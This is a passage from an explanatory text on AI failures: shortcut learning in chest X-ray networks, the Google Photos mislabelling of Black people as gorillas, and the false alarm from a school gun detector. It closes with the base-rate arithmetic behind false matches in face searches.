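Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell with 100 per cent accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department, because the two used scanners from different manufacturers. The researchers noticed this difference only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent), so the type of scanner could help a network predict the diagnosis.

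### COVID-19 X-rays from separate collections

In 2020 many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Several took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined what such networks learn.

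DeGrave's team combined 408 COVID-positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. A second dataset had positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain, and the team expected it to contain fewer shortcuts. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that other groups had published directions for building their models instead of the models themselves. So his team followed such directions to build hundreds of its own models, then audited them.

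The networks had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from their own dataset. DeGrave and colleagues report AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The Valencia networks also did much worse on the other dataset, even though their images all came from one region. Simpler networks did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted Valencia images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling is less likely to be the cause.

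The team then edited the images, swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's score rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds, or from about a one-in-a-million chance of COVID-19 to about 50 per cent. The positive image's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still almost 99 per cent. Moving the shoulders of another negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised its score from −11.24 to −4.77, which is still under 1 per cent. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size generally had much less effect. The markers and shoulders clearly influenced the networks, but in two of these three examples the edit did not change the answer.

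DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. They support well the claim that some of it came from shortcuts that fail at other sites. It is harder to judge how much of the rest also came from shortcuts, because they showed that networks could use features such as the patient's sex at both sites but did not measure how much the networks relied on them. The networks were experimental and did not guide anyone's treatment, so the fault counts as a near miss.

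### Ink beside moles and models that tie

Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before photographing or removing it. Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019 that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on such ink. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use that study to explain a type of failure they call structural. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information missing from the photograph, such as the patient's history. The most accurate model for those photographs therefore has to use the ink. But a clinic would use the network to help make that judgement, before anyone has marked the skin.

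Removing such images can leave researchers with much less data. *Deep learning-level melanoma detection by interpretable machine learning and imaging biomarker cues* describes how researchers reduced 668 images to 349 by excluding those with ink, hair or other features that interfered with their measurements. In a separate study, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology Image Analysis*, Winkler's team tested a commercial system, Moleanalyzer Pro, on six sets of images. The system did well on most sets but worse on melanomas under nails and on mucous membranes. The test compared parts of the body and types of melanoma, so it does not show whether ink still misleads such systems.

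D'Amour and colleagues mainly study a different problem, which they call underspecification. Suppose the lung patch in the invented hospital were right 90 per cent of the time, the same as the mark. A network that used the patch would then do as well at the first hospital as one that used the mark, but at the second hospital it would get 900 images right and the other would get 500. Nothing in the training data favours the better network, so which one training produces may depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets, among other things, the network's starting weights.

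D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly trained networks for medical imaging and other uses, changing only details such as the random seed. The networks scored similarly on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests, which measure how a model responds to particular changes in its input. A hospital that has tested one network therefore cannot assume that a retrained version will behave the same way, even if the developer used the same data and code.

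### Ways to detect a shortcut

Testing a model at another hospital is the most direct check for shortcuts, but it can miss those that work in many places. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead. As with the asthma rule, the data reflect the care that patients received. The network could pass a test at any hospital that treats patients this way, yet miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

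A model may perform worse at another hospital for reasons other than a shortcut. The patients may be less ill, or the hospital may label its images differently. At Mount Sinai, for instance, the labelling software counted an image as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

Altering the image gives better evidence of cause, but someone has to suspect the right feature first. Zech and colleagues' result with the 49 regions suggests that hiding everything outside the lungs may not be enough, since traces of the hospital can also be present inside them. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to isolate the lungs and another to classify them, and still found signs of bias from the database.

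A saliency map is a picture that shows which pixels moved the model's output. DeGrave and colleagues calculated the importance φᵢ of each pixel i with a method called expected gradients:

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Here x is the X-ray, x′ is a reference image drawn at random from the training data, and f is the model's output. As α goes from 0 to 1, the reference turns into the X-ray. The derivative measures how strongly the output responds to pixel i at each α, and E is the average over many references and values of α. If a pixel is 0.8 brighter than in the reference and the output rises by 3 for each unit of brightness, the pixel's importance is 2.4.

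DeGrave and colleagues' maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, image corners and the diaphragm. Such pictures can help people notice a fault. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* recounts an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Almost everyone who saw explanations of its outputs, produced by a different method, worked out what was wrong.

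Maps are much weaker as evidence that a model is sound. They show where the influential pixels are, but not which property of those pixels matters. If a network relies on the sharpness that a certain scanner gives to the whole image, the map may still highlight the lungs and reassure a doctor. In Bassi and Attux's study, the highlighted areas matched those that radiologists considered important, but the model was still biased. A map can also change with the choice of reference image, which is why DeGrave and colleagues averaged over many. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* presents maps of individual scans as showing that the model is "paying attention to relevant locations", which is more than a map can establish.

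### What later tests found

Later results have been mixed. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether one irrelevant property, such as sharpness, was enough to separate positive from negative COVID-19 images, using networks built to respond to only that property. Either sharpness or contrast alone was enough in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither was enough in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This suggests that careful collection helps, although testing for sharpness and contrast cannot rule out other shortcuts.

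Performance can also fall within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from the same institution, taken from different but overlapping periods, and found AUCs of 0.76 and 0.67 (*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*). The gap may have causes other than shortcuts.

Some pneumonia models have done much better on new patients. The one in *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* had an AUC of 0.9949 in its main test and 0.9835 in a second group. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* reports an AUC of 0.923 for a commercial product on 948 emergency patients with breathing difficulties. The product detected 95.4 per cent of the cases, but also flagged about a third of the patients without pneumonia. A large drop in performance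 on new patients is therefore not inevitable, although these results do not show which features the models used.

All of these networks were built for a narrow range of diagnoses. Newer medical models that handle both images and text can learn from far larger collections, but more data alone does not protect them from learning shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that shortcuts persist in very large datasets, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, also cautions that adding data does not necessarily help. Developers have to test whether a particular large model relies on shortcuts.

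Models that answer written questions about an image have an extra source of shortcuts, because the wording of a question may hint at its answer. Geirhos and colleagues recommend checking how well a model does without the information it is supposed to need, and mention a test in which models answered questions about a film they had not been shown. Developers could test a medical model the same way by withholding the X-ray. If its score hardly changes, the score is weak evidence that it can interpret X-rays.

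## Photo tagging that labelled people as animals

An X-ray network looks for a few diseases in one kind of image, while a photo app has to label whatever its users photograph. The app also shows users its labels without a specialist checking them first.

In May 2015 Google released its Photos app, which grouped pictures by what they showed. On 28 June Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in Brooklyn, found that the app had put selfies of himself and a friend, both Black, under the heading "Gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter. According to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, the other groups in the screenshot looked right, and included airplanes, skyscrapers and a graduation.

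Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, replied about two hours later and asked permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) reports that Google resolved the problem within 14 hours. Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". In BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, Zunger describes two longer-term fixes: working out which words need care in photos of people, and recognising dark-skinned faces better.

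ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) reports that, according to Zunger, the app had also labelled people of all races as dogs. But racists have long compared Black people to apes, and *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful AI-generated images, cites research showing that the association persists and can influence how people judge others. Labelling a Black person as a gorilla therefore does much more harm than labelling someone as a dog, even though the technical error is of the same kind.

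As an immediate fix, Google stopped using the label "gorilla". In 2018 the magazine Wired tested the app with pictures of many animals. Đuđić Kalinin, in *There, I fixed it*, reports that searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing, while "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked. Google confirmed to Wired that it had blocked "gorilla" in 2015 and the other three terms later.

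The New York Times repeated the exercise in 2023 with 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and it no longer found baboons or orangutans. Apple's app also failed to find most primates. It returned a result for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), Google said that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". The Times test appears to be the latest with a published method. Museum of Failure's undated exhibit page, *Google PHOTOS*, states that the block was still there "nearly a decade later" but describes no test.

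Other companies had similar failures. WNYC also reports that in 2015 users complained about the photo site Flickr automatically tagging people as "animals" and concentration camps as "jungle gyms". In 2021 Facebook apologised after its software offered people watching a video of Black men more "videos about primates". The video had been online for more than a year. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Facebook disabled the recommendation feature and said it was investigating the cause.

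### How a tagger chooses a label

A typical tagger has a fixed list of labels. For each picture, a neural network calculates a raw score for every label, and many taggers then turn these into shares that add up to 1 with a formula called softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the raw score of label k and pₖ is its share. The app shows label k if pₖ is above a threshold.

Suppose a tagger has only the labels "dog", "cat", "car" and "bridge", and someone uploads a picture of an otter. The raw scores are 3 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and −1 for each of the others. Softmax converts these to 0.71 for "dog", 0.26 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of the others. There is no chance that the picture shows a dog, but "dog" would pass a threshold of 0.5.

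If all four raw scores were 10 points lower, the shares would be exactly the same. Softmax keeps only the differences between the labels' scores, so the shares don't show whether any label fits well. With four labels, at least one always gets a quarter or more. Some taggers instead score each label separately, so every score can be low. The app will still show the highest-scoring label if the threshold is low enough. Google did not publish which design it used in 2015.

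The effect of the label list is easiest to see in OpenAI's CLIP model. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so a user can give it any list of labels without retraining it. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes a test on photos of faces. The list had 14 labels for people, one for each combination of seven racial categories and two genders, plus three labels related to crime and four for animals, including "gorilla". CLIP chose an animal label for 14.4 per cent of the Black faces, 7.6 per cent of the Indian, 5.5 per cent of the white and none of the East Asian.

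*Evaluating CLIP* (2021) reports that young people were the most likely to receive an animal or crime label. When the researchers added "child" to the list of possible labels, those errors fell drastically for people under 20. The model and the photos had not changed, so some of the errors depended on which other labels were available. The test also required CLIP to label every face, so an app that hid low-scoring labels would have shown fewer of these errors.

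A share between 0 and 1 looks like a probability, but an app can use it as one only if the model is well calibrated. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) tested CLIP-style models on 597 photos of people with eight labels, one of which was "human being". A reliable probability for that label would have been close to 1. A model trained on 400 million captioned pictures gave it 0.186. One trained on 2 billion gave it 0.094, less than the 0.125 it would have received from an equal split among the eight labels. Most of the score went to "criminal" and "suspicious person". The scores for "human being" were low partly because softmax makes the labels compete even though they overlap, since a criminal is also a human being.

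### A threshold for unequal costs

A tagger that treats all mistakes alike can use the same threshold for every label. It needs different thresholds if some mistakes do more harm. Let B be the benefit of showing a correct label and C the cost of showing a wrong one, and count showing nothing as zero. If the label has probability p of being right, showing it is worth on average

pB − (1 − p)C

This is above zero when pB + pC is greater than C, so the app should show the label only if

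p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong label does as much harm as a correct one does good, B and C are both 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If the harm is 999 times the good, the threshold is 0.999.

| Invented label | B | C | Show if p is above | Average value of showing it at p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.96 |
| "Gorilla" | 1 | 999 | 0.999 | −19 |

The value of 999 for C is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the harm of such an insult. Even if C were 99, the threshold would be 0.99, far above what is sensible for cats.

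The rule works only if p is reliable. Suppose a tagger gives 1,000 pictures a score of 0.9995 for "gorilla" but only 980 of them show gorillas. All 1,000 pass the threshold. The 980 correct labels give 980 units of benefit, and the 20 wrong ones do 19,980 units of harm. Raising the threshold is therefore not enough unless someone also checks how often the highest scores are wrong.

A single threshold is also cruder than necessary, because it treats all mistakes alike, even though calling a chimpanzee a gorilla insults nobody. Suppose a picture has a 0.95 probability of showing a gorilla, 0.0001 of showing a person and 0.0499 of showing something else. If a wrong label does 999 units of harm when the picture shows a person and 1 unit otherwise, and a correct label does 1 unit of good, the expected harm is about 0.15 and the expected benefit is 0.95. The app should therefore show the label,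 but the single threshold would have hidden it. Zunger's plan to be careful with certain words in photos of people fits this approach, but it works only if the system recognises that a photo contains a person.

### What may have caused the Google error

Google apologised without publishing a cause. The most common explanation is that the training data contained too few dark-skinned faces. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) blames a lack of training data and implicit bias, but offers no evidence from inside the company. PetaPixel writes that Google itself gave this explanation, but the statements that the BBC and CBS News printed in 2015 do not mention training data. Zunger promised better recognition of dark-skinned faces, which suggests that Google knew of a weakness there but does not show what caused it.

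Poor lighting may have contributed to the error. Alciné told WNYC that the photos came from a concert, and concerts are often dark. Google could have tested this by brightening the pictures and running the tagger again, but it published no such result. Lighting and training data could also have combined to cause the error, if the training photos included few dark-skinned people in dim light.

In 2020, the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch edited a picture in which Google's Vision Cloud service had labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". When it put a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand, the label changed to "monocular". This is good evidence that the colour of the hand affected that result, just as swapping markers on X-rays revealed a shortcut. It does not show that the service made more such errors with dark-skinned people in general. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes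 after its Vision AI produced racist results* reports that Google had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, and that Agathe Balayn, a researcher who tested several images, thought the service might be inaccurate without being statistically biased.

A lack of testing is another plausible cause. Deborah Raji, a specialist in computer vision, told AlgorithmWatch that companies were only beginning to set up formal processes to test for such failures. An ordinary test would easily have missed this one. If a tagger mislabels one in 100,000 photos of people as gorillas, a test on 10,000 such photos has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a mislabelled one. If the error affects only dark-skinned people, at the same rate, and they appear in 500 of the photos, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. The app's users will still find the error because there are so many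 of them. By 2024 nearly half a billion people a month were using search in Photos, according to Google, so an error that reached one in a million of them would affect about 500 people every month.

Scott and Yampolskiy class the case as "negligent", meaning the makers did not foresee it but could, and perhaps should, have done. They also think it would have been very difficult to prevent. Both judgements are reasonable. Anyone who knew the history of the insult could have put "gorilla" on a list of dangerous labels, but making the tagger reliable enough to use that label safely was much harder.

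The tagger may also have treated all errors as equally bad. Standard training methods do this unless developers change them, so they don't train a model to avoid harmful mistakes more than harmless ones. Zunger's remark about words that need care suggests that Google had not paid enough attention to how much harm different errors could do. That is an inference from one remark, and Google has not published how it weighted errors or set thresholds.

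These causes could all have contributed, and the evidence does not show how much each did. Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, adds that the people who labelled the training pictures may have used racist terms. He concludes that nobody can identify the precise causes of later, similar errors without an independent audit.

### Unequal error rates, then and now

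*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, provided better evidence that image software worked less well for some groups. They tested commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The error rate was as high as 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men, according to *Fairness through Feedback* (2025).

A single accuracy figure can hide such a gap. If a program with those error rates were tested on 950 lighter-skinned men and 50 darker-skinned women, it would make about 25 mistakes. Its accuracy would be 97.5 per cent, even though it misclassified a third of the women. *CIFA* (2026), which presents a method for finding groups that a face program handles badly, also warns that overall accuracy can hide such failures.

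*Gender Shades* makes it more believable that Google's tagger had trouble with dark-skinned faces, but it did not test animal labels or the matching of one face with another, which has led to wrongful arrests. It did influence the companies it examined. A 2019 follow-up study found that they had updated their programs and substantially reduced the gaps, as *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts.

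More recent models do much better on that task. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) tested Google's Gemini and three open models, Qwen, Phi and Gemma, on pictures of people. Accuracy at naming a person's gender varied little between men and women, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Results for skin tone were much less even. The three open models correctly named the two darkest of six skin types in at most 5 per cent of cases, while Gemini was right in 78 to 97 per cent of cases across all six. These figures show that a model can perform evenly across groups on one task and unevenly on another. They are weak evidence about the risk of an animal label, because a model that misjudges someone's skin tone may still recognise them as a person.

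### Removing the label as a repair

Deleting "gorilla" from the list reliably prevents the app from showing that word. This is equivalent to setting the label's threshold above 1, so that no score can pass. There is a good argument for deleting the label when gorillas are rare in users' photos. Suppose a million pictures include 500,000 of people and 100 of gorillas, and the tagger finds 90 of the gorillas. For 99.9 per cent of its "gorilla" labels to be correct, it could mislabel at most about one in 5.5 million photos of people. To be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low, testers would need more than 16 million photos of people without one such error.

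The restrictions prevent people from searching for their own pictures of gorillas. A blogger who had such pictures found none when he searched Apple's app, as *suggested searches in apple photos* (2019) describes. Most people would hardly notice, but a zookeeper or wildlife photographer would. Google's restrictions also went beyond apes. In Wired's test, a search for "black man" returned people in black-and-white photographs, and a search for "African American" returned a picture of a grazing antelope.

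Deleting a word does not teach the model to recognise people, so it can still produce another insulting label. Kayser-Bril tested a picture of dark-skinned cartoon characters that an iPhone had filed under "Animals". Google's Vision service labelled it "Mammals", but not a version with lighter skin. These were drawings, so they are weak evidence about photographs, but they do suggest a repair that removes less than deleting a label entirely. Apple's software had also labelled the characters "People", and Google's had returned "Human Body", so a rule that hid animal labels whenever the system also detected a person could have caught both errors. The rule would have to exempt ordinary labels such as "dog", because people often pose with their dogs, and it would fail whenever the system did not detect the person.

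Google kept the "gun" label for the thermometer picture but adjusted the confidence scores, and three days after the test the service no longer returned "gun" for it. Adjusting scores preserves more of the tagger's ability than removing a label, but users must trust the company to choose a safe threshold. Removing "gorilla" was a sensible emergency measure, because the great harm of a wrong label outweighs the small benefit of a correct one. It is harder to defend as a permanent measure, partly because outsiders can't tell from the app whether the underlying model has improved.

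### Whether newer models make the same mistake

Vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in sentences, usually have no fixed list of labels from which a company could delete a word. In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), researchers gave Gemma-3, an open model from Google, a portrait of an elderly man. Gemma-3 described him correctly when the portrait was upright. When they turned it 90 degrees, the model described "a very old proboscis monkey" with animal fur, and at 180 degrees it described a gorilla. The researchers attribute these errors to the man's wrinkles, though they varied the picture's rotation.

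This is one picture of one man, so it shows that a recent model can make such an error, but not how often or for which people. Blocking the word "gorilla" would not have been enough, because the model also described "an aged primate face with heavy fur". A developer would have to check the meaning of whole sentences.

Researchers still test whether models associate people with animals. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) describes a test in which models match photos of faces with captions that call a member of a named group either a "criminal" or an "animal". Since both captions are wrong, the test can compare the strength of two harmful associations, but it can't measure how often a model would choose "animal" if "person" were available.

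Larger training sets have not clearly solved the problem. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) explains that a model like CLIP can learn harmful associations from the text that accompanies web images. It also cites research in which larger datasets led models to learn subtler human biases. Adding more pictures of dark-skinned people would not remove those associations if the captions were insulting.

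Google now offers Ask Photos, a search tool based on its Gemini models, alongside the older search. Users can chat about a particular photo, according to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*. No published test appears to measure how it describes primates or how often it mistakes people for them.

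## Weapon alarms and face matches when the target is rare

Some American schools run software that searches camera images for guns, and police forces search databases of faces for suspects. Almost none of the images these systems examine show a gun or the suspect, so nearly all their alarms can be false even if they make very few mistakes per image. These mistakes can lead police to point guns at someone or arrest the wrong person.

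### Why nearly every alarm can be false

In the underpass example, 30 per cent of the alarms were correct. The general formula for positive predictive value (PPV) is

PPV = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Here s is the sensitivity, p is the base rate and f is the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. The numerator is the share of all cases that produce a correct alarm, and the denominator is the share that produce any alarm. When p is tiny, the result depends mainly on how s·p compares with f.

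Suppose a school district's cameras produce 10 million frames a day, its gun detector raises a false alarm on one harmless frame in a million, and there is one real incident a year. The detector then raises 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If it never misses a gun and the real gun appears in a single frame, s is 1, p is one in 3.65 billion and f is one in a million. The PPV is then about 0.03 per cent, even though the detector classifies 99.9999 per cent of frames correctly. For half the alarms to be correct, it could raise only one false alarm a year, or one in 3.65 billion frames.

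It makes more sense to count alerts than frames, because a real gun would usually appear in many frames, which the software could combine into one alert. Developers can also require the software to detect a gun in two frames in a row. This would cut the false alarm rate from one in a million to one in a trillion only if the errors were independent. They are not, because a student who holds a bag at a misleading angle will probably still be holding it that way in the next frame.

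A detector with a low PPV can still be useful. If someone spends a minute checking each alert, 3,650 false ones take about 61 hours a year, which a district might gladly accept in exchange for early warning of a shooting. The danger is that somebody will treat an unchecked alert as a sighting of a gun.

### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that police pulled up, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found only an empty Doritos bag. A gun detector made by Omnilert had raised an alert about him.

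Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the intended procedure. The software sends an alert when it finds something that looks like a gun, and trained staff in the district's safety office validate or cancel it. The office notifies the police only if its staff validate the alert. Other administrators and staff receive alerts and cancellations only for their information.

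Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials in November 2026. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* summarises their complaint, which adds two steps to the district's timeline. No court has ruled on the allegations.

| Time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 p.m. | The software flags Allen, and Omnilert's own monitoring team checks an image and approves the alert | Complaint |
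| 7:04 | The alert goes out | District |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it | District |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct | District |
| 7:21 | A dispatcher sends officers | Complaint |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | District |

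The first officer arrived about 17 minutes after the cancellation. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner reported the findings the following month. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Someone doing this on a phone could miss the separate text message cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and hearing from police that officers had cleared the school grounds.

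The alert had gone to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. Investigators heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because the district supplied no attendance logs.

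Each hand-off also removed information. By the time officers arrived, the alert had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, without the details the precinct needed: that it came from a gun detector and that three people had already rejected it. *Omnilert*, a campaign page from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the groups representing the students, recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. This is a better safeguard than another reminder to read text messages, because it would still work when someone forwards an old screenshot. But the dispatcher would have to know that the report began with an alert, so the group also wants responding officers told when a call came from an AI system.

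### What each side blames

By the definition used here, the system as a whole failed, because police pointed guns at unarmed students. Omnilert and the district both said soon after the incident that the technology had worked as intended. In one sense it had, since the software flagged something suspicious and the reviewers rejected the alert within two minutes.

After the lawsuit, Omnilert said the incident "should not have happened" and apologised for the students' fear. In its statement, printed in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the company argues that the software should alert a person to anything that might be a gun, because missing a real one is the worst outcome, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district blames a breakdown in its procedures. It said the principal had contacted the school's officer without knowing that the safety office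 had cleared the alert. The district retrained administrators and police.

The students allege that Omnilert's reviewers should have recognised the bag, that the school had inadequate procedures for cancelled alerts, and that police searched them unlawfully. Their lawyer, Lon Engel, says the principal overrode the cancellation, while the inspector general says the principal missed it. According to WMAR-2 News, the suit also claims that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but did not review it before drawing their guns.

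The accounts even differ on what fooled the detector. A company spokesperson said the lighting on the bag and other image problems made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general found that the detector had responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. An investigator could help settle this by altering the image, as researchers did with the X-ray markers, to remove the bag but leave the hand unchanged, and then running the detector again.

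The inspector general found no racial bias, partly because the software detects objects and does not take race into account. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that Allen's grandfather still believes the software singles out Black people. Software that is never given a person's race can still make more errors on dark skin, as some photo taggers did, so its design cannot rule out bias. One false alarm is not enough to establish bias either. A proper test would have people with different skin tones hold the same harmless objects in front of the same cameras.

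### What the county's numbers show

According to the inspector general, Omnilert has sent thousands of alerts to Baltimore County staff since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports the lawsuit's claim that more than 99 per cent were therefore false positives. But a correct alert doesn't always require a call, for example when the detector spots a police officer's pistol. The share of correct detections could therefore be above 1 per cent, though probably not by much.

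Engel says the county gets 12 false positives a day. WMAR-2 News gives no source for his figure, but it is consistent with thousands of alerts over two years. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so at that rate each would produce a false alert about once every two years. Assuming the software examines one frame per second from each camera, it would make about one false alert per 68 million frames. Even so, somebody in the county would have to reject an alert every two hours on average.

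According to the complaint, the Kenwood alert had a confidence rating of 90 per cent. If that were a calibrated probability, nine in ten alerts with that rating would show a gun. That is hard to reconcile with the county's record, unless most of its alerts have much lower ratings. A principal who sees "90 per cent" could reasonably take it as the chance that a student is armed, so it would be safer to display how similar alerts turned out in the past.

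Human review helps a great deal, but most police calls can still be unjustified. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 alerts show a real threat, and reviewers pass on 99 per cent of the real threats and 2 per cent of the false alerts. The police then get about 10 justified calls and 20 unjustified ones. Review has raised the PPV from 1 per cent to 33 per cent, but two in three calls still send officers after someone harmless. If reviewers passed on only one false alert in 1,000, about nine in ten calls would be justified.

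The AI Incident Database lists a later reported Omnilert false alert in the same county as Kenwood, at Parkville High School in November 2025, which led staff to move students.

### Weapons that detectors miss

False alarms would be easier to accept if these systems reliably found weapons. Futurism describes a lawsuit over a shooting at a Nashville school where Omnilert's software was running under a $1 million contract. The suit alleges that the company claimed its product could have mitigated or prevented the massacre at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Florida. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said after the Nashville shooting that the gun was not visible because of where the shooter and the weapon were.

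If he is right, the software may have worked as designed and still given no warning. A camera system's sensitivity to visible guns is different from its sensitivity to all guns brought into a school. If it detects 95 per cent of visible guns, but only 30 per cent of guns come into view before a shooting, it gives warning of about 29 per cent of all guns. A school that buys the system based on the 95 per cent figure will overestimate how well it is protected.

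Walk-through scanners that detect one kind of hidden weapon can miss another. Education Week (2023) reports that a student in one district stabbed a classmate with a knife that scanners from Evolv Technology had apparently failed to detect. The district kept the scanners in its elementary and middle schools but replaced them at the high school with airport-style metal detectors and bag scanners. Students now take longer to get in, but administrators are more confident that staff will find knives. Acting superintendent Brian Nolan thought the Evolv system might stop someone with a bomb or rifle, but said that a high school student's weapon of choice was a knife.

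*Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026), a security trade press article, cites a district where a camera system identified six real firearms. Baltimore County Councilman Julian Jones said officials had shown him examples in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, but the district's statement does not describe them. Finding six guns could matter enormously, but judging the detector also requires knowing how many guns it missed, how many false alerts it raised, and whether staff would have found the six anyway.

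The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools* quotes Dmitry Sokolowski, the founder of the rival company VOLT AI, who does not believe the Kenwood incident would have happened with his product. He says a person confirms that each event is real before it goes to a school or an emergency dispatcher. That alone is weak reassurance, because people also reviewed the Kenwood alert. Baltimore County's reviewers correctly cancelled it, but if the complaint is right, Omnilert's own reviewers had already approved it.

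### Searching a database for a face

Police often have a photograph of a suspect but no name. In a face search, a neural network turns the photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face. Developers train the network so that pictures of the same person produce more similar lists than pictures of different people. The system scores how similar the suspect's list is to the list for each face in a database, then returns the highest-scoring candidates in order.

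Checking a traveller against their passport photo takes one comparison, while searching a million mugshots takes a million. If each innocent person's photograph has a chance f of passing the match threshold, searching N such photographs produces N·f false matches on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. The table uses an invented f of one in a million.

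| Photographs in the database | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | more than 99.9% |

A larger database is also more likely to contain the culprit. Suppose police run 1,000 searches against a million photographs. The database contains the culprit in half of the searches, and the system finds 90 per cent of those culprits. The searches return 450 correct matches and about 1,000 false ones, so 31 per cent are correct. If the database grows to 10 million photographs and contains the culprit in 80 per cent of searches, the system returns 720 correct matches but about 10,000 false ones, so only 7 per cent are correct. Police can solve more cases with the larger database if they check every match carefully, but each match on its own is weaker evidence.

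Some face recognition systems always return a fixed number of candidates instead of only those who score above a threshold. If the culprit isn't in the database, the system still puts an innocent person at the top of the list, because ranking first only requires scoring higher than everyone else in the database.

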